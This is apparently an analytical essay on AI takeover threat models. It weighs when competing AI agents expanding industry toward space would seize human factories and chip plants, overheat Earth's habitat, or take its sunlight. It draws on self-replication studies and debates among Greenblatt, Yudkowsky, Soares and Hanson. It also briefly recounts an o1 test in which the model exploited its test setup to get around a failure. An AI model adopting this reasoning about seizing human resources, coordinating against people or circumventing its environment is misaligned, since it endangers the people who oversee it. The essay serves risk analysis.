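A lone agent loses almost nothing by waiting, but only if it is patient. Greenblatt warns that an AI's slight concern for people may not protect them if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than one part in a million of what it could otherwise get, by its own standards. Very little impatience would cause a loss that large. An agent that values things 3% less for each year of waiting loses about 0.25% of their value in a month, 2,500 times Greenblatt's figure.

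But an AI that impatient would hardly care about other galaxies. At 3% a year, anything it had to wait a thousand years for would be worth less than a trillionth as much as the same thing now. It would mostly want what it could build within a few decades, on Earth or nearby, and human holdings would make up a much larger part of that. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because much of what the AI wanted might lose its value before the takeover was complete, and the AI would be more willing to accept a deal from humans in the meantime.

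### Agreements to hold back

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain from an agreement to leave human holdings alone, if each could tell whether the other was keeping it. In the example where humans hold 10%, suppose one system secretly takes a tenth of the human holdings before its rival notices, and the two then split the rest. The cheat ends up with 50.5% of industry and a lead of about ten days, rather than 106. Under proportional division, it gains half a point and loses c, so it does worse by cheating if c is more than half a point. Under winner-takes-all, however, a ten-day lead could be worth half of space.

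Early detection can therefore make an agreement stable in one kind of race but do little for it in the other. Detection might also be difficult, because rivals could watch a power station's output without knowing who was directing it. An AI system could appear to leave humans alone while running a factory through software the factory's owners had bought, or through a company that nobody connected with the system.

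The AI systems may have little reason to make such an agreement, because mutual restraint saves each of them only c. If taking human holdings delayed each system by only two months, the delays would cancel out, and each would still get half of a reachable universe that had shrunk by one part in 30 billion. Neither system would lose much, even though humans would have lost everything they owned for almost no benefit to anyone.

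One commenter on Soares's post suggests that AI systems might split the universe between them and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another replies that coordination is hard for reasons that apply to any agents, so it isn't clear why AI systems would find it easier to deal with one another than with people. A third compares AI systems to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered everyone else.

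If AI systems coordinated and could trust each other to hold back, leaving human holdings alone would again reduce each system's eventual resources by billionths rather than whole percentage points. One system that cared slightly about people might then be enough to get their safety written into the agreement. All the systems that mattered would have to take part. Greenblatt notes that if some AI systems want a fast industrial expansion, it will happen even if others don't, unless they coordinate or the reluctant ones actively fight it.

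### Damage to the habitat

An agreement to leave factories and farms alone would not stop agents from overheating the planet. By the earlier estimates, waste heat adds about 1°C of warming after five doublings of today's power use and about 8°C after eight. Suppose two equal agents reach the fifth doubling together, then one stops growing to protect people while the other continues to the eighth. The second agent then has eight times as much industry and gets 89% of space under proportional division. The agent that stopped gets 11% instead of 50%, a loss of 39 percentage points. By comparison, an agent loses 5 points if its rival takes all of a 10% human holding.

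A lone agent that stopped at the fifth doubling would be about three and a half years behind, if it could continue growing equally fast off Earth. It would lose less than a billionth of the reachable galaxies as a result. Two rivals with the same option might both keep growing on Earth, because neither could accept moving off-world three doublings smaller than the other. A race could create much stronger pressure to ruin Earth's climate than to seize anything people own.

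Shelters might solve part of this problem. One suggestion in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes is that an AI could grow at full speed until it could build them, and pause only while it moved people in. The people it saved would still lose nearly everything except their lives. If growth was fast, the pause would probably last less than a month. But in a race where industry doubled every month, a month's pause would cut an agent's share of space from a half to a third.

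### Would people let it happen?

A critic of Greenblatt's notes argues that people would fight back while industry boiled the oceans, and that either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. The critic thinks there are few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions of people as a side effect and tolerates the rest. The critic's estimates imply that about 89% of people would die if an AI took over, while Greenblatt's imply about half.

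Greenblatt assumes in his figures for industrial expansion that the AI already has effectively all power, so resistance at that stage would achieve little. He treats deaths during the takeover separately and says it could kill most people or almost no one. He expects more deaths if the AI is weak, because a weak AI would find it harder to win without killing, though it might also spare people to keep human allies for a while. In replies to commenters, he adds that coups often kill few people, and that an AI able to build up power gradually might only provoke a stronger response by killing. Some commenters object that coup leaders want a population to rule, which an AI would not need.

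Resistance can also protect people before an AI has that much power, because it raises c. Suppose humans hold 10% and space is divided proportionally. If resistance would make an AI lose more than 5 percentage points of space by taking human holdings, both AI systems would do better to leave them alone. If the winner takes everything instead, that loss would have to exceed 50 points.

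## How much must leave Earth before off-world industry can grow on its own?

An agent whose industry grew in space would have less reason to fight people for factories on Earth. But off-world industry has to start from a seed, the first equipment sent from Earth, and for now only factories on Earth can make one. How long an agent would need those factories depends partly on how heavy the seed must be and partly on what the new industry must keep importing.

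Space could count as "reachable" at any of three thresholds:

- **Landing.** Agents can deliver equipment to the Moon or an asteroid and operate it there.
- **Replication with imports.** Off-world machines can build most of a second set of machines from local rock and sunlight, while Earth supplies the remaining parts.
- **Replication without imports.** Off-world machines can make everything they need, including computer chips.

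Engineers achieved landing in the 1960s. Nobody has achieved replication of either kind, even on Earth, where it should be easier.

### Why the last few percent are the hardest

A self-replicating industry's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. An industry with 95% closure imports the other 5%. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, examines closure for a self-replicating factory on the Moon.

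A factory that makes all its own parts must also make the tools for the job, and those tools have parts of their own. Freitas and Zachary (1981), describing the same lunar factory, explain when the list of parts ends. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for making them add an average of 0.5 new kinds for each kind made. The 500 new kinds require another 250, and so on, until the list ends at 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the list ends at 10,000, and if it is 0.99, at 100,000. At 1 or above, it never ends. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so a complete list must exist, but Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small a complete industry could be.

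Chips probably make the list much longer, because a chip plant needs extremely pure materials and many precise machines with few other uses. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, likewise requires a fully closed factory to make every component and every tool used to make the components.

Rare elements are the other difficulty. The NASA study calculates how much lunar soil a factory must process to get enough of each element:

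soil per kilogram of product = element's share of the product ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil from the dark plains is about 13% iron, and the study assumes that 93% of each element is recoverable. Building a machine that is half iron would take about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. But the soil has only 14 parts per million of copper, so building a machine that is 0.1% copper would take about 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram.

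A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram it made. The NASA design uses 18 elements and needs only 45 kilograms of soil. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of each kilogram made. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may make sense to stop at 90 to 95% closure and import the rest as "vitamins", the engineers' term for light parts that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

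### When imports have to double too

If an off-world industry relies on Earth for a small, fixed share of its supplies, those imports are easy to provide at first, but they must double whenever the industry does. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) find that without local chipmaking, a lunar industry's chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

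By one estimate, landing one tonne near the Moon's poles takes about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. All the world's rockets together lift a few thousand tonnes to orbit a year, enough to land about 1,000 tonnes on the Moon. The table shows how large a lunar industry could get before it needed more than 1,000 tonnes a year from Earth, if it started at 100 tonnes and built its own mass in new equipment every year.

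| Share of new equipment imported | Size at which 1,000 tonnes a year is too little | Doublings from 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 tonnes | 6.6 |
| 4% | 25,000 tonnes | 8 |
| 1% | 100,000 tonnes | 10 |
| 0.01% | 10 million tonnes | 16.6 |

Beyond that size, growth would no longer be exponential. An industry that imported 1% of its equipment would add 100,000 tonnes a year, taking ten million years to match the mass of everything humans have built. A thousandfold increase in launch capacity would allow only ten more doublings. An agent could build a large industry with partial closure, but to outgrow Earth it would need to import almost nothing.

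If operators on Earth guide the machines, the industry depends on Earth for control as well as parts. Metzger and colleagues think people could guide robots on the Moon despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, but not in the asteroid belt. Capable AI could replace the operators, but it would need computers, and so more of the chips that are hardest to make off Earth.

### A 100-tonne factory

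In NASA's 1980 design, robots dig lunar soil and bring it to a factory that extracts the elements, makes parts and uses them to expand itself. Solar cells form a roof over the site, which starts out 120 metres across and uses about 1.7 megawatts. The initial equipment, or seed, weighs 100 tonnes and makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

Both numbers are trial values. Freitas and Zachary say that 100 tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could deliver to the Moon. That figure also lay between an earlier estimate of 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. A much smaller seed might have needed a different design, because some equipment works poorly below a certain size. For example, a plant that extracts elements with acid has to weigh about a tonne.

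Freitas and Zachary calculate that the factory could make about a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18. They assume that all the machines work together on each new unit and that new machines start work immediately. Under these assumptions, an industry that makes its own mass in a year doubles in about 8.3 months. If each unit instead worked alone on a copy of itself, doubling would take the full year, and output after ten years would be about 51,000 tonnes a year, a twentieth as much.

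### Starting with less than a full factory

Metzger and colleagues make the seed smaller by starting with equipment that can't copy itself. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. About 5% of its mass is electronics. This equipment makes crude machines from poor alloys, so the next generation weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare the improvement over later generations to going from the machinery of the 1700s to that of the 2000s in a few decades.

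At first Earth supplies whole machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips. Lunar industry makes 90% of its own electronics in the third generation, and 95%, 99% and 100% in the next three. The process takes about 20 years.

The study is best known for estimating that this could take as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon. But that version ends with only 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. A faster version starts with 41 tonnes landed and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. That is eight more doublings of equipment, and Metzger and colleagues put the slower version about eight years behind. If the robots work slowly, the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes.

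Production speed matters at least as much as the mass of the seed. The 3D printers available when Metzger and colleagues did their work would have taken up to ten years to make each generation of equipment. They want printers at least four times faster, and suggest casting many of the parts. Having solar power 40% of the time rather than 70% also cuts total growth by more than a factor of ten.

They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators. Its most ambitious step is having robots make computer chips on the Moon within about two decades. AI that could do all human work would make this more believable, but chipmaking would still require heavy equipment.

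Later designers also leave the hardest parts until last. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a volunteer project to update the NASA factory. The project's technical leader aims for 99% self-replication by weight before starting a "battle" over the remaining 1%. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a self-supporting space industry is feasible but would probably take several decades of work to establish.

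### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, begin at a much later stage, with a plan to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. A square kilometre of solar panels on the planet powers machines that launch material into space, where it becomes solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury to launch more material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into launching, that half of Mercury's material is suitable, and that turning material into working collectors takes five years.

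Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. The formula given earlier for growth with a construction delay gives a doubling time of about eight months for the swarm. This is much shorter than the five-year processing time because each square metre of collector supplies enough energy to launch material for more than 100 others a year. If processing took six months, the swarm would double about every six weeks.

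The plan includes energy for reprocessing the rock but does not model building the mines, refineries and launchers, which would have to be large from the start. The first square kilometre of panels would supply about 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of that could launch roughly a million tonnes a year. NASA's 100-tonne seed makes 100 tonnes a year. At that ratio, turning half of the launched material into collectors would take about 500,000 tonnes of equipment. Agents might manage with less, because a collector is simpler than a factory, but the plan's 31 years still leave out a long stage of growth, since getting from 100 tonnes to a million takes more than 13 doublings.

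The blogger thequantummilkman argues in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that heat would become the limit about two decades into the plan and could add anything from decades to millennia. At 2,000 kelvin, about the melting point of Mercury's rocks, the planet can radiate about 67 million terawatts. If an equal amount of power went into lifting material, dismantling the planet would take around 850 years. Agents might avoid the problem by making much lighter collectors, which would need less of Mercury, or by mining asteroids, which are spread out and lose heat more easily.

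This objection matters a great deal for anyone who wants to collect all the Sun's light quickly, but much less for outgrowing Earth, because 67 million terawatts is more than three million times the power humans use now.

### Counting the doublings

The crossover is the point at which off-world industry equals industry on Earth. How far away it is depends on what one measures. Every row of the table starts from NASA's seed, except the one for a million-tonne colony. All the rows assume that growth never slows and that the industry can make all its own parts.

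| From | To | Doublings | Time at one a year | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 megawatts | Human power use now (20 terawatts) | 23.5 | 23.5 years | 2 years |
| 1.7 megawatts | Earth's power use after eight more doublings | 31.5 | 31.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 tonnes | Everything humans have built (1 trillion tonnes) | 33 | 33 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 million tonnes | The mass of Mercury | 48 | 48 years | 4 years |
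| 100 tonnes | The mass of Mercury | 61.5 | 61.5 years | 5 years |

The figure for everything humans have built overstates how much off-world industry must grow to catch up with Earth's, because most of that mass is buildings and roads. The figure for present power use leaves out growth on Earth. If both industries doubled at the same rate, the off-world one could catch up only after Earth's ran out of room to grow, about eight doublings from now, so it would take about 31.5 doublings off Earth to match Earth's power use.

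A larger seed makes little difference. Ten times the mass saves 3.3 doublings, so a 1,000-tonne seed would match everything humans have built after 30 doublings rather than 33. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a self-copying machine for interstellar travel might eventually weigh as little as 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. They give 500 tonnes as a conservative upper limit. Starting from 30 grams rather than 100 tonnes would add about 22 doublings, which would take only three weeks if such a small machine could copy itself every day, but there is no known engineering method for building one.

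Growth rate matters more than the size of the seed. Doubling every six months instead of every year would cut the time needed to match everything humans have built from 33 years to under 17. An agent would have to launch a seed of ten million tonnes to save as much time. An agent that could soon improve its design might therefore do better to wait a few months and send machines that double faster.

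### What Earth's industry is worth after launch

Everything in the seed has to come from Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* reports a "million-dollar-per-kilogram" cost of delivery to the Moon. At that price, delivering 100 tonnes would cost $100 billion, or one part in 4,000 of the world's productive capital. An agent that controlled only a tiny share of industry could therefore launch a seed, if it could get rockets, launch sites, chips and precision machinery.

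Once off-world industry is growing, the value of sending it more ordinary machinery falls quickly. Suppose the industry has reached a million tonnes and doubles every year. Landing another 1,000 tonnes of the same mix of equipment would use all the world's present launch capacity for a year, yet it would put the industry only about half a day ahead.

The industry would still depend on Earth for parts it can't make. If chips account for 0.1% of the mass of its machines, a million tonnes of equipment would need 1,000 tonnes of chips from Earth to double. Chip plants on Earth could therefore become more valuable to the off-world industry with every doubling, even as steelworks lost nearly all their value to it.

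A stockpile would provide only brief independence from Earth. Each doubling needs as many imported parts as all the earlier growth combined, so an agent that had stockpiled as many chips as it had already used could double only once more if Earth stopped supplying them. To keep growing after that, it would have to build its own chip plants before the stockpile ran out.

### Space industry in late 2026

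The most ambitious current plans are for data centres in orbit, where solar panels can stay in constant sunlight. According to Leicht, who writes about AI policy, Google has a programme called Project Suncatcher, and SpaceX is developing a line of computing satellites. A startup called Starcloud has run an Nvidia H100 chip in orbit and raised $250 million. It plans 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing.

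Leicht estimates that each gigawatt would take about 250 launches, so Starcloud's plan would need about 5,000. Matching human power use with satellites built on Earth would take 5 million. Leicht adds that launches still cost too much, cooling and networking remain difficult, and maintenance is nearly impossible. The industry expects to solve these problems, partly by sending spare satellites instead of repairing broken ones.

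Even if all this works, orbital data centres won't replicate themselves, so a large stock of chips in orbit could help to run an off-world industry but couldn't build one. An orbital data centre makes its own electricity, but its chips and panels, including replacements, come from factories on Earth, and China makes most of the panels. If the satellites lasted five years, Starcloud would need 1,000 launches a year just to stay at 20 gigawatts.

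Projects on the Moon are closer in purpose but much smaller. The United States aims to have the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030, and a government study called LunA-10 explored how shared power, communications and other services could support a lunar economy. For now, lunar missions bring their power, water and data storage from Earth. An outpost supplied this way would add to what agents could land, but it would become a seed only if it could turn lunar soil into working machines.

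Asteroid mining is further behind. Japan's Hayabusa2 brought about 5 grams of asteroid material to Earth in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought about 120 grams in 2023. Industry in space would have to process millions of times more material, and do it where the material is found. NASA's MOXIE instrument made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air, which shows that a machine can make a simple product from local material, though making an electric motor that way would be much harder.

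Engineers can work on replication itself without leaving Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume concluded in 1982 that they could start on a simple laboratory demonstration immediately. Alex Ellery at Carleton University in Canada is working towards a machine that can make most of its own parts, including the metal ones. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* explains that circuits, actuators and sensors might at first come ready-made from Earth. A factory that could copy itself from ordinary desert rock, with nobody working in it, would be stronger evidence than thousands more satellites that off-world industry could soon grow by itself.

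## Does the pressure on human holdings fade once space is reachable?

Once off-world industry can copy itself, everything people own becomes a smaller addition to it with each doubling. Let W be an agent's off-world industry and H be human holdings, measured in the same units. By the time-lead formula, an agent that took all those holdings would gain:

gain in doublings = log₂(1 + H/W)

| Off-world industry compared with human holdings | Gain in doublings | Time gained at one doubling a year | Time gained at one a month |
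|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth as large | 10 | 10 years | 10 months |
| A tenth as large | 3.5 | 3.5 years | 3.5 months |
| Equal | 1 | 1 year | 1 month |
| 10 times as large | 0.14 | 50 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.0014 | Half a day | 1 hour |
| 1 million times as large | 0.0000014 | 46 seconds | 4 seconds |

If people still own nearly all the industry on Earth, the third row is the crossover. After that, each doubling of W roughly halves the gain. If an agent has its own factories on Earth, they count toward W too, which lowers the gain from the start.

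### Landing changes little

When NASA's 1.7-megawatt seed landed, people would still be using about 12 million times as much power as it did. If industry doubled once a year, the seed would take 23.5 years to match them, and the gain from taking human holdings would take another ten years to fall to half a day. The pressure would therefore last for decades after agents first reached space. It would last longer if people's industry kept growing, because H/W falls only while off-world industry grows faster than human holdings.

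The formula treats a factory on Earth as being as useful as one in space. That is reasonable for an agent's total strength, but resources on Earth add to its growth in space only through what it can launch. Suppose the agent takes over all the world's present launch capacity for a year, enough to land 1,000 tonnes on the Moon. If its lunar industry weighs 100 tonnes and doubles every year, the extra equipment puts it three and a half years ahead. If the industry already weighs 10,000 tonnes, the same cargo puts it only 50 days ahead.

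Rockets would therefore lose most of their value to an agent within about seven doublings after the first landing. Chip plants would keep their value for as long as the industry imported its chips. Demand for both would probably peak well before crossover, when several agents might want them at once, so the first landing could begin the most dangerous period for their owners.

### Would an indifferent agent spare the sunlight?

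The gain from taking human holdings never quite reaches zero, however large W becomes. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Yudkowsky considers an agent that would want even a gain that small. An AI that had enclosed the Sun in a Dyson swarm would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight it collects by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it, and Yudkowsky expects an AI with no interest in people to treat sunlight the same way.

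Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy their sunlight. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything with less labour. In his example, trading hot dogs for buns cuts one country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But this calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it doesn't compare trading with a neighbour to taking the neighbour's land. Comparative advantage didn't save horses from slaughter when cars arrived. If an AI could produce more with Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange, it would do better to take the sunlight.

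An AI content with a few gigawatts would leave the Sun alone. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building more ambitious AIs because those make more money, and that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a weakness in the testing system, started a new copy of the target, and had it print the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems makes AI persistent, but persisting at an assigned task is very different from trying to capture all the available sunlight.

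Critics of the billionaire comparison note that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Defenders reply that he chose the causes, and that supporting people would be only one of countless things an AI could use sunlight for. One critic suggests imagining that Arnault took over a woman's company when it made $77 a year and built it into one making $170 billion. He would probably let her keep the $77 if she needed it to eat. This seems closer to humanity's position, since people would be asking to keep something they already had, but it still assumes Arnault has ordinary human sympathy.

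Others argue that trade usually beats war even between very unequal powers, which is why countries without armies can survive. AI systems would also start out under existing laws and property rights. But both protections weaken as W grows. If AI systems produced everything and people lived on rent or taxes, the systems would only have to agree among themselves to stop paying.

In a later addition, Yudkowsky explains that he rejects only the idea that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that didn't care about them. An AI that did care wouldn't need a large solar system, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, although growing the food would take far more. He is right on this narrow point. If the pressure on human holdings fades, an agent can spare people more easily, but that doesn't give it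 a reason to.

A gap in the swarm might not be enough to keep Earth livable. Collectors must release the energy they absorb, mostly as infrared, and a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would send Earth about as much infrared as it now receives in sunlight. That could keep the planet from freezing even if the swarm blocked all sunlight, but if a gap let sunlight through as well, Earth would absorb more than twice as much energy as it does now. An AI that wanted to prevent this would also have to direct its waste heat elsewhere.

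### The nearest resource

A different objection is that agents would use up Earth before they turned to space. The asteroid belt has far more metal than Australia, but companies still dig strip mines in Australia. Better technology would make spaceflight easier for an AI, but it would also make strip mining easier. By the time Earth was depleted enough for space to look attractive, there might be too little left for people to live on.

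Which resources are nearest depends on where an agent's machines are. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 22 times as much energy as lifting it out of the Moon's, so a lunar factory has little reason to import iron from Earth. But an agent can expand in both places at once, and its machines on Earth would still use Earth's resources. The objection is therefore right about the industry an agent keeps on Earth, however rich its industry elsewhere becomes.

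Companies may also leave for space before they run out of anything on Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* explains that the main argument for orbital data centres is the cost of energy. If energy in orbit turns out to be cheaper than energy on Earth, even after launch costs, companies could have reason to move while plenty of desert is still empty. But the chips would still come from Earth, so the move would ease pressure on land and power stations but not on chip plants.

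### Small leads and possible rivals

A close race could keep small gains valuable for longer. Using the contest formula given earlier, an agent that starts level with its rival and adds a small fraction H/W to its industry gains about this much extra space:

extra share = (k ÷ 4) × H/W

If H/W is one in a thousand, the agent gains 0.025 percentage points when shares are proportional (k = 1) and 2.5 points when k is 100. The gain halves each time W doubles, so it takes 6.6 more doublings to shrink to the same size when k is 100 than when k is 1. The pressure would never fade only if the race were perfectly winner-takes-all. A real race wouldn't be, because accidents would also affect the outcome, and one failed launch could easily matter more than half a day's lead.

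Agents might also want to remove people for reasons unrelated to what they own. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares raises the risk that people would build a rival. But if an agent's industry were already a thousand times larger than human holdings, a rival built then would start about ten doublings behind, even if people gave it everything they had. This motive therefore fades too, unless a newcomer could win with better technology or do serious damage without growing first.

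### Different pressures at different times

Redwood Research's notes list several ways industrial expansion could kill people by default, including boiling the oceans, using the biosphere for energy or material, and taking Earth apart. Agents would have reasons to do these things at very different times.

| What agents would want or damage | When the pressure is greatest | What mainly drives it |
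|---|---|---|
| Launch sites, chip plants and other working industry | Before crossover | Value per unit |
| The human habitat | From about the fifth doubling of power use on Earth | Number of competitors |
| Earth's sunlight | The last few doublings of a Dyson swarm | Total value |
| Earth's mass | After agents have used matter that is easier to reach | Total value |

Early on, launch sites and chip plants are scarce, so each one can noticeably affect an agent's growth. Competition makes agents want these facilities sooner, but even a lone agent with very little industry would find them useful.

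The habitat is different because no agent gains much from a hotter planet. Rivals might still overheat it because any that stopped growing first would fall behind, and the pressure would probably fade too late to help. Earth has room for only about eight more doublings of industry, while off-world industry would need about 31.5 to catch up. Off-world industry would therefore have to double about four times as fast as Earth's to catch up before Earth runs out of room.

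A square metre of sunlight is worth very little to an agent that already has most of the Sun's output, but the sunlight reaching Earth still totals thousands of times more power than people use. The pressure would come late, because going from present human power use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings. It could then arrive suddenly. A swarm of collectors spread evenly around the Sun would block only about 1% of Earth's direct sunlight when it was 1% complete, but its final doubling would block the last half.

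Earth's mass is a poor target by comparison. Dismantling Earth takes about seven times as much energy per tonne as dismantling Mercury. The Sun's entire output could supply the total energy in about a week, but under the temperature limit used earlier for Mercury, waste heat would stretch the work to around 15,000 years. People on the surface would die near the beginning, so these obstacles help them only by giving agents good reasons to use other planets first.

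### Selection among settlers

Over much longer periods, agents that use up whatever they find might displace those that hold back. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models settlers who spread from star to star, where each star belongs to whoever arrives first. He assumes that settlers differ in what they want, act independently, and pass their habits on to the colonies they found. After enough generations, only the settlers who move as fast as possible remain at the frontier.

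Suppose a colony has the resources to launch 1,000 probes, and only one survives to found another colony. If the colony flew its probes more slowly and two survived, it would have more descendants, but they would fall behind. Any settlers with resources to spare could use them to go faster, and those that did would take over the frontier until nobody there had any to spare. Hanson therefore expects only one probe from each leading colony to survive on average.

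Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers would take whatever supported fast growth and ignore resources that took too long to use. Earth would not be passed over in this way, because expansion would start there, where the only working industry is. Hanson also finds that settlers generally shouldn't leave their home system until growth there begins to slow. If early settlers followed this strategy, they would compete for everything useful in the solar system before many of them left for other stars.

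Sandberg answers that evolution needs many generations to have this effect. If probes travel 50 light years at a time, crossing the galaxy takes about 2,000 generations. In his plan with Armstrong, probes go straight to other galaxies and then spread to the stars inside them, so there are far fewer generations of selection. He concludes that settlement need not waste a significant share of the universe's resources, although he admits competition might lead to different strategies. The disagreement depends heavily on whether probes can survive trips between galaxies. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes they can't reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in one go.

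Even over many generations, selection need not remove all concern for people. One reply to Hanson supposes that instructions to do something worthwhile after settling might slow a probe by a trillionth, leaving it only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Settlers with such instructions could race as hard as anyone else until little was left to claim, then use what they had for other purposes. An instruction to spare inhabited planets should slow a probe no more than that, although settlers that obeyed it would lose whatever those planets could have added to the race.

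We can also infer little about Earth from selection at the frontier, because the frontier would soon be far away. In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai suggested that regions might concentrate their resources on their borders and leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that this would last long. In his later essay, he explains that a few settlers who stayed behind could fill the whole area again. Competition selects only weakly against staying, so Hanson thinks these settlers' behaviour could be fairly arbitrary. They could also defend a star against distant invaders, because an invasion would use more resources than it gained. People on Earth might benefit from that defence, but it wouldn't protect them from the agent providing it.

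### Protection or postponement

Whether people who survive the early period remain safe later depends on why they survived. If an agent spared them because it needed their chip plants, they would lose that protection once it could make its own chips. If it spared them because they could fight back, the protection would weaken as its industry outgrew theirs. But if it cared about them even slightly, sparing them would become easier as it grew richer, because it would be giving up a smaller share of its resources.

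In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to resist an AI takeover, and expects the takeover to then cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, it would be a good sign if people survived the early period, since an agent that meant to get rid of them would often have done so during the fight. But a patient agent might prefer to wait until after crossover, when fighting people would delay it less. People on Earth could find it hard to tell whether an agent was waiting or meant no harm.

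A small constant risk can also add up to more than a large risk that fades. Suppose agents have a 10% chance of seizing human holdings during the doubling after crossover, and the chance halves with each later doubling. The total chance is then about 19%, however long growth continues. Suppose there is also a constant 1% chance per doubling that agents destroy people's habitat for some other reason. Over 44 doublings, that adds up to about 36%. These numbers are made up, but they show why falling demand for factories is not enough to make people safe.

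People could also keep everything they own and still lose most of what they might have had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which a superintelligence looks after people as well as possible, but only with the resources it allots to them. If people kept Earth and all the sunlight that reaches it while agents took the rest, they would go from owning nearly all industry to having less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

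People may have their best chance to secure more lasting protection in the dangerous period before crossover, while agents still need things that people own. Hanson makes the related point that while a home region is growing quickly, later and richer forces can overtake settlers who want to break away from common rules, but once growth slows, the rules become much harder to enforce. An agreement to protect Earth would have to be in place before crossover and keep working after the agents no longer needed anything from people.
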